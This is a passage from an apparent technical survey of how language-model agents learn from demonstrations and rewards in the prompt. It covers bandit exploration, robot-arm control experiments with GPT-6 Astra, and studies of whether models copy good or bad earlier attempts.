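The last row of the table is relevant to cases where the demonstrator knows more than the model, although the researchers did not design it to test this. In those examples the player went straight to the right cabinet, as if it already knew where everything was, so the prompt never showed a search. Three of the four models did somewhat worse, as one would expect if they had learned to skip the search. But GPT-4 did much better, and the paper does not explain why.

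Including mistakes in the examples had a more consistent effect. Verma and colleagues added two failed actions to each example, along with the game's reply that nothing had happened, but no advice about what to do next. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose from 27.6% to 43.3% and GPT-4's from 23.3% to 50%, while the other two models' rates changed by only a few points. This is consistent with the argument for demonstrating how to recover from mistakes.

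These results come from early 2024 models in a single game. Later evidence is less negative, such as the gains that Matsutani and colleagues got from demonstrations on other websites. Fine-tuned agents can also be sensitive to surface details. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) cites work in which agents fine-tuned on expert trajectories failed after small changes to the interface.

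### Showing a model how to explore

In a bandit problem, a good demonstrator tries out the arms and gradually settles on one. Each choice depends on all the earlier choices and rewards, so the demonstrator may act differently in the same situation. Because it responds to the rewards, the prompt has to include them. The model then has to imitate how the demonstrator uses rewards to choose.

UCB, the algorithm that favours arms with a high plausible payoff, gives each arm a the score

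average reward of a + α √(log t / N(a))

and picks the arm with the highest one. Here t is the number of choices so far, N(a) is how often it has picked this arm, and α sets how much it explores. Suppose α is 1, and after 22 choices the first arm has an average reward of 0.6 from 20 pulls and the second an average of 0.5 from two. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.39 = 0.99 and 0.5 + 1.24 = 1.74, so UCB picks the second. A model that copied the most frequent choice would pick the first, and so would one that simply preferred the higher average.

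*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested whether ordinary language models can explore without being trained to. The prompt described a bandit problem and included the history of choices and rewards. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, extended the set-up to 16 bandit problems, in which the five or 20 arms were videos or items of clothing to recommend. They added two harder problems in which the model recommends films to users with different tastes.

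On their own, the models explored badly. On problems where each choice either earns a reward or does not, UCB picked the best arm in 33% of its first 100 choices and 65% of its first 1,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash, given a summary of the results so far, barely improved, going from 9.3% to 10.7%. From the start, it also chose its least-used arm far less often than UCB did.

Nie and colleagues tried to teach exploration by putting five complete runs of UCB from other bandit problems in the prompt, or by fine-tuning the model to predict UCB's choices. They gave the model either a raw history, which lists every choice and its reward, or a condensed one, which gives a few figures for each arm. For the film problems, these figures were the two parts of UCB's score, so the model only had to add them for each arm and pick the arm with the largest total.

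The table shows each method's win rate, which is how often it earned significantly more reward than the other methods in the comparison.

| Method | Bandits, Flash | Bandits, Pro | Films, Flash | Films, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, no demonstrations | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Raw history, five UCB runs | 27.5 | 39.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Condensed history, no demonstrations | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
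| Condensed history, five UCB runs | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
| Raw history, fine-tuned | 65.6 | – | 28.6 | – |
| Condensed history, fine-tuned | 28.3 | – | 89.3 | – |
| UCB itself | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

(The paper is inconsistent about the 50.2. Its table describes the condensed history as UCB's two terms, and its text as a summary of averages and counts. Without demonstrations, Flash scored 34.8 with that summary, so the demonstrations helped on either reading.)

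Neither model improved on the bandit problems after reading raw demonstrations, even though five runs of UCB contain at least 1,500 choices. Demonstrations helped Flash when the histories were condensed, but much of the exploration had then already been done outside the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model, got worse with demonstrations in three of the four comparisons and did not improve in the other. Nie and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted its usual way of reasoning through a problem, but they did not test this.

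Fine-tuning worked considerably better than prompting. The best fine-tuned version of Flash outperformed Pro on both kinds of problem, and with UCB's two terms in its input it came close to UCB on the films. With raw histories it reached only 28.6 on the films, so it had not learned to do the underlying calculation. Fine-tuning also used 50 runs for a bandit problem and 200 for the films, while prompting used five, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

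Nie and colleagues found that what Flash learned from demonstrations carried over to harder problems. They took runs from easy bandits with five arms and tested the model on difficult ones with 20. Its win rate was 34% without demonstrations, 43% with them in the prompt and 48.4% after fine-tuning. They also report that easy demonstrations work better in a prompt and hard ones work better for fine-tuning. That finding is less certain because the easy runs had condensed histories and the hard ones had raw histories, so either the difficulty or the history format could explain the result.

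*LLMs are Greedy Agents* identifies three causes of such failures. Models favour frequent actions, a bias that demonstrations could easily strengthen. They are also greedy, settling too early on the best option found so far. Finally, they fail to act on what they know. Ruoss and colleagues mention this *knowing-doing gap* too, noting that models can discuss chess expertly but play it badly. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, reinforcement learning that used the model's own written reasoning also increased exploration and narrowed the gap. Unlike the fine-tuning in EVOLvE, this method optimises a reward directly.

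Training also has an advantage over prompting outside exploration. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, used tasks in which an agent either works, for a reward that rises with its energy, or recharges, for a small penalty. How reliably these actions change its energy varies from task to task. The prompt contained two episodes by an optimal policy, with rewards. The researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version fine-tuned on optimal episodes from 3,200 other tasks, and measured the share of the optimal reward that each lost.

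| Steps in the episode | Random choices | Demonstrations in the prompt | Demonstrations and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

In five-step episodes, two demonstrations were enough to avoid most of the loss. In 15-step episodes, the model that had only the prompt did little better than chance. Errors that build up as the model acts could explain this drop, but longer episodes also require more planning about when to recharge, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

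The fine-tuned model still needed good demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the two optimal episodes in its prompt with random ones, its loss over five steps rose from about 3% to about 20%. In a version of Dark Room, where only the demonstrations reveal the hidden goal, the model earned about 95% of the best possible reward on goals absent from its training.

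## Tests in robot control

Controlling a robot arm from a prompt is harder than playing a text game. The model has to work out exact positions and angles from camera images, and an error of a centimetre can make the arm knock over the object it is reaching for.

Researchers first trained networks specifically to learn from demonstrations in a prompt. ICRT (2024) takes recorded camera images and arm movements as its prompt and predicts the next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Instant Policy (2025) is another such network. RICL (2025) further trains an existing robot policy to use examples. At every step, a search program finds the four recorded frames that look most like the current camera image and gives them to the policy, along with the action the demonstrator took in each.

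RICL relies heavily on its demonstrations. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of RICL with demonstrations of the wrong task. Its success rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks from its training and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight new tasks. Even with the right demonstrations, it failed every attempt at five of the new tasks.

Keypoint Action Tokens and RoboPrompt (both 2024) prompted general language models that had no robot training. Separate software turned each demonstration into a list of numbers written as text, such as the positions of key points on the objects or the gripper's positions at important moments. The language model continued the list, and a program converted its output into movements.

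Newer models can read the camera images directly. In September and October 2026, four research groups tested whether demonstrations help one such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, choose a robot's movements without any change to the model's weights. The results ranged from a clear drop in performance to a very large gain.

### A test in which demonstrations did harm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran the broadest comparison. They used RoboDojo, a simulator with 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as stacking blocks, folding clothes and plugging in a charger. At each turn the model receives three camera images and the current position of both arms, and outputs a target position, angle and opening for either gripper. A program plans the path and moves the arm, and the model then receives the result. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of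 2,100 attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same set-up.

The researchers then added to the prompt one demonstration of the same task with the objects arranged differently. They tested two versions of the demonstration. One contained camera images, each with the grippers' position written in the same form as the model's own commands. The other described the same recording in prose. They ran each version once on ten arrangements of each of 34 tasks, 340 runs per version, and compared the results with the model's earlier attempts at the same tasks and arrangements.

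| Tasks | No demonstration | Images and positions | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks never completed without a demonstration | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 19 tasks completed at least once without one | 41.1% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| All 34 tasks | 22.9% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The demonstrations changed more outcomes than these averages suggest. With image demonstrations, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. If demonstrations made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the fall with images may be due to chance. With text demonstrations, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, a split so uneven that chance is a very unlikely explanation. These estimates treat all trials as independent, although trials of the same task are probably related. Text demonstrations improved results on only one task, Press by Number,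 where successes rose from five out of ten to eight.

Zhang and colleagues tested only single demonstrations and did not determine whether the losses came from the content, the format, the longer prompt or chance.

### The form of the demonstration

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* compared eight prompts on five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulator that varies features of a scene such as its layout, lighting and camera angle. The demonstrations came from expert recordings of the same task under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra made ten attempts at each task with each prompt, so every figure below is based on 50 attempts.

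| Demonstration in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| First and last frames | 46% |
| Frames from the whole recording | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Actions, first and last frames | 66% |
| Actions, frames from the whole recording | 82% |
| Actions, written steps | 82% |
| Actions, frames from the whole recording, written steps | 86% |

With so few attempts, a difference of less than about 18 points from the first row could easily be chance. The gain from written steps alone is smaller than that, and the loss from showing only the first and last frames is close to it. The evidence that including the recorded actions helps is stronger, because three pairs of rows differ only in whether the actions are included. Across those pairs, successes rose from 94 to 115 out of 150 when the actions were added.

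Two episodes suggest what each form of demonstration contributes. In one, the model had to take a bowl from inside a cabinet. Without a demonstration, it chose a different bowl, on top of the cabinet. With frames, it chose the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its grasp. With written steps, it found an approach that worked. In the other, the model had to put a mug in a microwave. It kept reaching straight down, where the door was in the way, until the recorded actions led it to try a different arm angle. It adapted the recorded movements to the new scene instead of replaying them.

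Demonstrations helped more on 36 scenes that the researchers built to require awkward rotations and tight passages, where they more than quadrupled the success rate. In one group of four scenes, the robot had to put two mugs in a box with their handles pointing the right way. It completed all four with demonstrations, up from none without them. It never stored a package in a drawer, even with demonstrations.

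On a real robot, one demonstration of a similar task raised successes from 10 to 20 out of 25. Simple pick-and-place worked every time with or without the demonstration, so the whole gain came from the other four tasks, each attempted only five times per condition. One of these tasks was emptying a cup into a drawer. Without a demonstration, the model sometimes kept trying to grasp objects inside the cup that the gripper could not reach. After seeing a demonstration, it tipped the cup and succeeded in all five attempts. In one attempt it poured out two objects at once, which the demonstration had not shown.

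### The plan and the final contact

In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks with a simulated two-armed mobile robot. For each task, a separate copy of the model made a demonstration from one training recording by choosing 10 to 18 images, pairing them with the recorded positions and actions, and writing a summary of the steps. With these demonstrations, the model had an average success rate of 46.7%. The best trained policy, which had learned from 6,600 recordings of the same tasks, reached 55.3%.

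To measure how much the demonstrations contributed to the 46.7%, Yao and colleagues removed them for two tasks, with 20 attempts per condition. In the first task, standing a picture frame against a pen holder, the robot succeeded once without a demonstration and 13 times with one. The demonstrator used both hands, and the model did the same in 17 of 20 attempts with the demonstration and one of 20 without it. Most robot tests measure only success, so this is unusually direct evidence that a model adopted the demonstrator's method.

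The second task was to fit a gear between two others. The model succeeded three times with a demonstration and three times without one. The demonstration still taught it where the gear should go. Without it, the model left the gear outside the assembly, and with it, the model carried the gear to the right place and lowered it. But in 15 of the 20 attempts, the final movement was not accurate enough to earn even partial credit.

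The model also used its demonstrations selectively. In one episode, the demonstrator had used a jug, but the instruction was to make a milkshake in the cup, and the model sensibly followed the instruction. In a dishwasher-loading task, the last image in the demonstration showed the door closed, but in seven of 20 attempts the model signalled that it had finished while the door was still open. Its output mentioned closing the door after loading in only one attempt, the only one that succeeded.

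### Several demonstrations and a different controller

In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) put demonstrations and the model's own past actions into the prompt in the same format. Each entry contains the images before a movement, the commands, a report of what the robot did, and the images afterwards. Labels distinguish the demonstrator's entries from the model's own. These labels could make the model less likely to treat its mistakes as examples to follow, but the researchers did not test this.

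Tests of the method on a real arm used three tasks: putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel diagonally and building a small bridge. The table shows average progress on a scale from 0 to 100, with five attempts at each task in each condition.

| Demonstrations | Average progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.45 |
| 1 | 63.33 |
| 3 | 78.89 |

The progress scores include credit for completed stages, such as 50 points for picking up the peg, so they are not success rates. With three demonstrations, the robot finished 8 of the 15 attempts: all five towels, two pegs and one bridge. In the other three peg attempts, it picked up the peg but stalled at the hole.

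The towel task also tested the model on unfamiliar towels. Average progress was 90 on one but only 40 on a larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model followed the demonstrated movement too closely and did not adjust it to the towel's size.

The simulation tests covered ten RoboDojo tasks in five arrangements each. Average progress was 45.6 without demonstrations and 60.6 when nine of the tasks had one. The tenth had no demonstration available, so its score stayed the same. Two tasks account for more than the whole gain. Build Tower rose from 16 to 100 and Fold Clothes from 4 to 84. Scores on the other eight fell slightly on average, though the score for sorting objects into classes fell from 100 to 71.

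Some of this gain may depend on the controller, the software that turns the model's output into movements and determines what the model sees next. On Fold Clothes, GPT-6 Astra scored 76 without a demonstration when Zhang and colleagues tested it with their own controller. The demonstration may therefore have made up for a weakness in RoboICL's controller on this task. The gain on Build Tower is more convincing, since the model scored about 16 without a demonstration under both controllers. With a demonstration, it averaged 81 in a larger RoboICL test of 50 arrangements.

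The controller matters even more in comparing the two papers' overall results. Across 30 tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 26.9 in the test by Zhang and colleagues and 50.6 with RoboICL. But on the eight open-ended tasks, RoboICL had no demonstrations either, and the average still rose by 20 points. In the three groups of tasks with demonstrations, it rose by 23 to 27. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from the controller. RoboICL lets the model look again after at most one second of movement, whereas the other controller can move the robot for up to ten. RoboICL also keeps images from the whole attempt, while the other controller keeps only those from the last two turns.

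Demonstrations compete with these images for space in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested four ways of dividing 24 entries between the demonstration and the model's record of its current attempt, each on four tasks. An equal split gave an average of 80.25. Giving 22 entries to the demonstration and two to the record lowered the average to 60.75, so the more detailed demonstration did not make up for the shorter record.

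The model can learn something from that record without any demonstration. Zhang and colleagues shifted every movement by a random amount, 10 centimetres on average, in eight scenes where GPT-6 Astra normally picked up the object. It still succeeded in three. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it succeeded in four, and in one of these it wrote after a wrong move that it had confused forward and back. But reversing the axes also changed the position limits in the prompt, which may have given the model a clue.

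### What might explain the different results

Any explanation of these results is a hypothesis, because no group has run all these demonstrations on the same tasks with the same controller. The form of the demonstration may matter, but broad categories such as "text" and "images with actions" do not explain the results. Text demonstrations lowered success by 10 points in RoboDojo and raised it by 14 in LIBERO-Plus. Images with gripper positions lowered it by 5 points in RoboDojo, and images with actions raised it by 18 in LIBERO-Plus.

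How the demonstrations record actions may matter more. The RoboDojo demonstrations gave the gripper's positions as fixed coordinates, which were correct only for the old arrangement of objects. If the demonstrator picked up a block at one end of the table and the new block is at the other end, copying the coordinates sends the gripper to an empty spot. RoboICL records actions as small movements from the current position, so "move down two centimetres and close the gripper" can still be right in a new place. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the model carried over positions from the old scene. None of the four papers tested this directly by presenting the same recording in both forms.

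Text may also have added less in RoboDojo because the prompt already described the task and its scoring stages. In LIBERO-Plus, the prompt without a demonstration contained only the instruction and current observations, so written steps could supply a plan that the RoboDojo prompt partly included.

The similarity between the demonstration and the test scene may also matter. RoboICL's real-robot tests moved the objects within a square 10 centimetres wide, and progress fell sharply with the larger towel. Some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus, such as different lighting, leave the required movement the same. In RoboDojo, the demonstration always came from a different arrangement. But the EBench scenes also differed from the training recording, often with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, and the picture-frame demonstration still helped a great deal. Of these tests, only the one with the larger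 towel compared familiar and unfamiliar objects using the same demonstrations, and its result is based on five attempts.

In most of the results, demonstrations seem to help when the model lacks a workable plan. They helped with the two-handed grasp, the cup and the microwave, where the model had the wrong approach, but not with the gear, where it lacked precision. When the model already has a good plan, a demonstration can only distract it or send it to the wrong place, as may have happened when RoboICL's score for sorting objects fell from 100 to 71.

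This could also explain why the averages differ. Three of the papers report their largest gains on a few tasks, several of them chosen for their difficulty, while Zhang and colleagues averaged results across 34 tasks. Demonstrations could help a lot on some tasks and still lower the average across many. In RoboDojo, demonstrations with images improved the results on seven tasks and worsened them on twelve.

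Demonstrations produced only two successes in 150 attempts on the RoboDojo tasks that the model never completed without them, so this account has to assume that nearly all of those tasks required more precision than the model had. It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks require too much precision. RoboDojo classes Build Tower as a precision task, yet RoboICL completed it in all five arrangements with one demonstration. A model that appears clumsy may be using a method that requires more precision than the task does.

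### Choosing demonstrations by their results

When many demonstrations are available, RICL chooses those that look most like the current scene. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether these are also the ones that help most. They used the trained RICL policy, not a general language model, and kept its weights fixed. Each task had 20 demonstrations, and they measured the usefulness of each one in three steps:

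1. They drew 60 random groups of five demonstrations and let the policy make ten attempts with each group.
2. They fitted a linear model that predicted a group's success rate from its members, which gave every demonstration a score.
3. They put the five demonstrations with the highest scores in the pool and tested the policy from new starting positions.

Across 19 tasks, the policy succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the highest-scoring demonstrations and 55.7% with those that looked most similar. Random groups did about as well, at 55.5%. The lowest-scoring demonstrations gave 43.8%, so the choice of demonstrations can change the success rate by more than 20 percentage points even when they all show the right task.

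The usual set-up provides all 20 demonstrations, which is harder to beat. Across 560 pairs of attempts on seven tasks, the best five demonstrations still outperformed the full set by 7.0 points. The advantage over choosing by similarity disappeared with groups of ten, perhaps because any ten of the 20 include a fair number of good ones.

Visual similarity distinguished tasks well when their scenes looked different. When two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, half the demonstrations selected this way were for the wrong task, no better than chance. Within a single task, how closely a group of demonstrations resembled the test scenes had almost no relation to the group's success (average rank correlation 0.10). This counts against the idea that a demonstration helps because it looks like the test scene. But these demonstrations all showed the same task in much the same setting,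 so the result may not hold for larger differences, such as a towel of another size.

When Li and colleagues scored individual demonstrations separately on two halves of the data, the two rankings barely agreed, so the method is better at finding a good group than at identifying the single best demonstration. It also needs 600 attempts per task. Trying ten random groups and keeping the best took only 100 attempts and gave about two-thirds of the gain. The researchers left out tasks that the policy nearly always or almost never completed, where the choice of demonstrations could have made less difference. Both methods need to know which attempts succeeded, and the demonstrations do not contain that information.

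### Practising after one demonstration

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, let the model practise before the test. They argue that a demonstration from another scene cannot show what will happen in the current one, and cite the losses in RoboDojo as an example. Their system, RoboScript, uses a language model with fixed weights. The model starts from one demonstration and writes what it learns into a text file, which it reads whenever it acts.

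The file describes the role of each object, the steps of the task and how to grasp things. It gives instructions relative to the objects, such as grasping a handle at its midpoint from the left. A program rejects any entry that contains coordinates from a particular scene. This check would prevent the kind of copying that may have done harm in RoboDojo, although the comparison does not prove that it did.

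The model first practises in the demonstrated scene until it succeeds repeatedly, then moves on to new training scenes in the simulator. It gets three kinds of feedback:

- After every action, a report compares the position it asked for with the position the arm reached, and says how far the gripper is open and whether it is holding something. A real robot could provide the same report.
- After a failed attempt in a new scene, a separate reviewing role of the model receives a diagnosis based on the simulator's exact knowledge of the scene. It uses the diagnosis to revise a copy of the file.
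- The system keeps a revision only if the model then succeeds in the scene where it had failed.

Suppose the model drops a mug because it grasped the rim. The report shows that the gripper is empty, and the diagnosis might identify the grasp as the cause. The reviewer changes the instruction from grasping the rim to grasping the handle, and the change stays in the file if the next attempt at that scene works. After practice, the file no longer changes, and the model handles new scenes without the diagnosis.

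RoboScript completed an average of 83.4% of attempts on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. The strongest trained policy in the comparison reached 61.7% after training on 50 demonstrations per task. RoboScript did about as well when the simulator randomised the appearance of the scenes, even though the model had practised only in plain scenes. With a lighter language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate was still about 78%.

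These figures do not show how much of the success came from practice. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, GPT-6 Astra completed 76.0% of attempts on the same 50 tasks with demonstrations and no practice. But that test used a different model and controller, with only ten attempts per task, and RoboScript had depth cameras and ready-made commands for grasping and placing. Any of these could explain the seven-point difference. Practice still added information about success and failure that the single demonstration could not provide.

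## Where reward still enters

When RoboScript handles a new scene, its prompt contains no scores, but success during practice determined which instructions stayed in the file. Reward can therefore shape a model's actions even when it is absent from the prompt. In-context reinforcement learning includes rewards in the prompt itself. If models improve there because of the rewards, an imitation prompt loses something valuable by omitting them, but if seeing past attempts is enough, the two methods are nearly the same.

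### Changing the rewards in the prompt

To find out which is true, Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt the same task many times, with up to ten of its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. They used 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes a short program, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes. ScienceWorld is a text game about simple science experiments. The researchers compared four versions of the prompt, in which they showed the true rewards, flipped them so that the best attempts looked worst, replaced them with random values, or left them out.

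The model did better with earlier attempts than without them, whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or missing. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming tasks. Replacing true rewards with random ones, or removing them, made no statistically significant difference on any benchmark, although these tests could have missed a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, the share of tests passed was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with none (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0).

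In that experiment, the attempts soon differed between conditions, so Kwon and colleagues also ran six models on 60 programming tasks with the same five attempts in every condition. They called a pair of model and task reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, with flipped rewards or with no attempts in the prompt. Only 14 of the 360 pairs met this test. Another 133 improved without meeting it, and 213 did not improve.

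The figure of 14 overstates the case against rewards. True rewards beat the empty prompt in 147 pairs. If rewards had no effect, the true ones should still beat the other two in about a third of those pairs, or 49, by chance. A count as low as 14 suggests that many pairs were ties, which the researchers classified as insensitive to reward. When they applied the same classification to the experiment with growing memory, half the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive.

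### Copying good and bad attempts

The clearest evidence comes from what the model copied. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming task in the prompt, had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 programs per condition, and counted how many had the same structure as one of those attempts.

| Prompt | Matches any of the ten | Matches the worst | Matches the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
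| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with all rewards set to 0 | about 27% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The first row is above zero because the model often writes the same program again without being shown it. Showing the model its attempts doubled the rate of copying. It copied its worst attempt more than three times as often as it would have written that program without seeing it, even when the prompt included the attempt's true low reward. Neither zeros nor an explicit instruction did much to stop the copying.

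Adding rewards made the model copy the worst attempt less and the best one more. Kwon and colleagues estimate that adding a reward changed an attempt's log-probability by at most 14% as much as showing the worst attempt did. In the table, however, showing the best attempt raised its copying rate by 0.7 points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a larger effect than either, raising its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

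The researchers also scrambled the attempts. The model's average reward on MBPP+ was 0.245 with its own earlier programs intact in the prompt. Shuffling lines within each program gave 0.243, and interleaving lines from two programs gave 0.251, although most of the resulting programs no longer ran. Using programs for other tasks gave only 0.122. In ScienceWorld, shuffling the actions within an episode did not reduce performance either.

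Kwon and colleagues conclude that the surface form of an attempt matters more than its content, much as Min and colleagues found for labels in classification. This conclusion is too strong, because a scrambled program still contains most of the right operations and variable names, and a shuffled list of actions still shows which objects and commands matter. The comparison also had no condition without attempts, so it does not show how much any of these prompts helped. The result still gives reason to doubt that a model learns a policy by imitating attempts in its prompt, since a policy specifies when to take each action and a shuffled record mostly preserves only which actions to take.

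The experiments covered open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small commercial ones such as GPT-5-mini, but the copying and scrambling tests used only Qwen-3.5-9B. The choice of tasks may matter as much. A capable model can often detect that a program is wrong without a reward, so the reward adds little, whereas in a bandit problem the rewards are the only evidence about the arms. The form of the reward matters too. In ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards did lower performance when they were given as words such as "failure" and "partial success" instead of numbers.

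### Evidence that models learn from rewards

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Reward Is Enough*. They also filled the prompt with earlier responses and their rewards. In their most successful version, they alternated between asking the model for a different response and asking for the best answer based on the responses with the highest rewards.

Their main test was the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers with simple arithmetic. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and separate calls to the same model scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was that the answer could still reach 24. After 50 attempts, the method had solved 90% of 100 problems. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though the researchers used the correct solution to pick the best attempt.

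A problem counted as solved if any attempt so far had succeeded, so some of the gain could have come from trying more varied answers. Song and colleagues tested this by asking the model for a different answer each time without showing it rewards, and it did significantly worse. Setting every reward to zero also lowered performance, but a zero marks every attempt as worthless, which is different from giving no reward. The real scores also showed which step of an answer had gone wrong, which is more information than a single total would give.

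In another of their tests, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, with only a numerical reward to guide it. The overlap with the real abstracts kept growing over 200 rounds, while methods based on repeated sampling or written reflection soon levelled off. This result is harder to explain away, because the model could not have known what the abstracts said, and scrambled imitation of its own guesses would not have supplied that content.

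Song and colleagues also found that in 597 of Qwen3-32B's 2,048 attention heads, attention to a response correlated with its reward, compared with about 100 expected by chance. So the network registers rewards, as Kwon and colleagues also found, but a head can attend to a reward without the model acting to increase it.

Both sets of results could be right if models do use rewards when these contain information that the attempts lack. Both papers use ScienceWorld, but with different models and prompts. Song and colleagues did not flip the rewards, which would have tested whether the model pursues high numbers or merely benefits from extra feedback. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes beyond this evidence by stating without reservation that a language model can maximise numeric reward at inference time.

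When a model improves after receiving rewards, that is weak evidence that it learned from them, even if training changed its weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines language models that improve through reinforcement learning with random rewards. Two versions of the same model, trained on the same answers and the same random rewards, had different results, so the outcome depended on the model's state before training.

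### Keeping only what succeeded

A reward has much more influence when it determines which attempts the model sees. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes an agent built on GPT-4o-mini that collects its own demonstrations. For the household game ALFWorld, the agent started with 18 human-written examples, then attempted 3,500 training tasks and stored only the successful attempts. At each decision, a search program put the six most relevant examples in the prompt.

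The success rate on new tasks rose from 73% to 89%. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o while keeping the original examples gave 88%. The first 100 training tasks were enough to reach 84%.

The prompt need not contain any scores for this to work, because the filter does the same job. Suppose the model chooses plans A and B equally often, and A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. Then 80% of the stored examples show plan A. If the model copies plans in proportion to the examples, it will choose A 80% of the time in the next round, and after another round of filtering the share rises to 94%. In general,

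π_new(a) = π(a) S(a) / Σ_b π(b) S(b)

where S(a) is the probability that plan a succeeds. Each round shifts the model towards plans that succeed more often than average. Sarukkai and colleagues compare their filter to reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method that imitates past actions in proportion to their reward.

Filtering by success still lets some bad examples through, because an agent can make a poor decision and succeed anyway. The researchers therefore added two more filters. They grew five databases in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best. They also calculated how often the agent succeeded when it used each stored attempt as an example, and kept only the best attempt for each training task. With both filters, the success rate reached 93%. On Wordcraft, a game about combining elements, only the second filter mattered. The basic method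 raised success from 55% to 64%, and adding this filter raised it to 72%.

### When failures stay in the prompt

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens without a filter. They tested three agents. One answered questions about health records by writing code, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each agent used its most relevant stored attempts as examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks done correctly.

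| What the memory contains | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Those and every new attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those and attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those and attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On health records, the agent did three times as well when it stored only correct attempts as when it stored them all. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. The agent then stored the copied mistake as another example. Filtering attempts against known answers is an ideal case, since in ordinary use a person or another program would need to check the agent's work.

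Remembering failed attempts does not always hurt performance. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested newer models with a memory of past attempts and their outcomes. On ALFWorld, this memory raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 84.4% and Gemma 4 31B's from 72.7% to 96.0%. Remembering general rules was less reliable. ExpeL, a system that derives rules from past attempts, helped those two models but reduced Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2%.

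A wrong rule can also come back after it is deleted. Suppose an agent concludes that mugs are always in cabinets and stops looking elsewhere. Its later records then contain only mugs found in cabinets, so it may derive the same rule from them again. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this. In their system, the agent writes new guidance for each task and deletes it afterwards. It uses past rewards to help decide whether to use the records as they are, extract a method from successes or write warnings based on failures. The system had the highest success rate on ALFWorld with two of the three models and was within a point of the highest with Gemma.

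Reward can act on any other part of a prompt in the same way. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes edits to an agent's instructions and adopts them only if they earn enough reward on held-out tasks. Researchers often make a similar selection by hand when preparing demonstrations. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, kept the Phoenix episodes with the highest returns. Reward also enters the training data of a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, through the optimal-action labels.

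### Reward in the model's own training

The language model that reads the demonstrations has usually had reinforcement learning too. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes the common version, in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards for further training. That book-length survey (2026) treats this as one of two main uses of reinforcement learning in language processing. The standard objective, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives it, is to maximise

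E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The best possible solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

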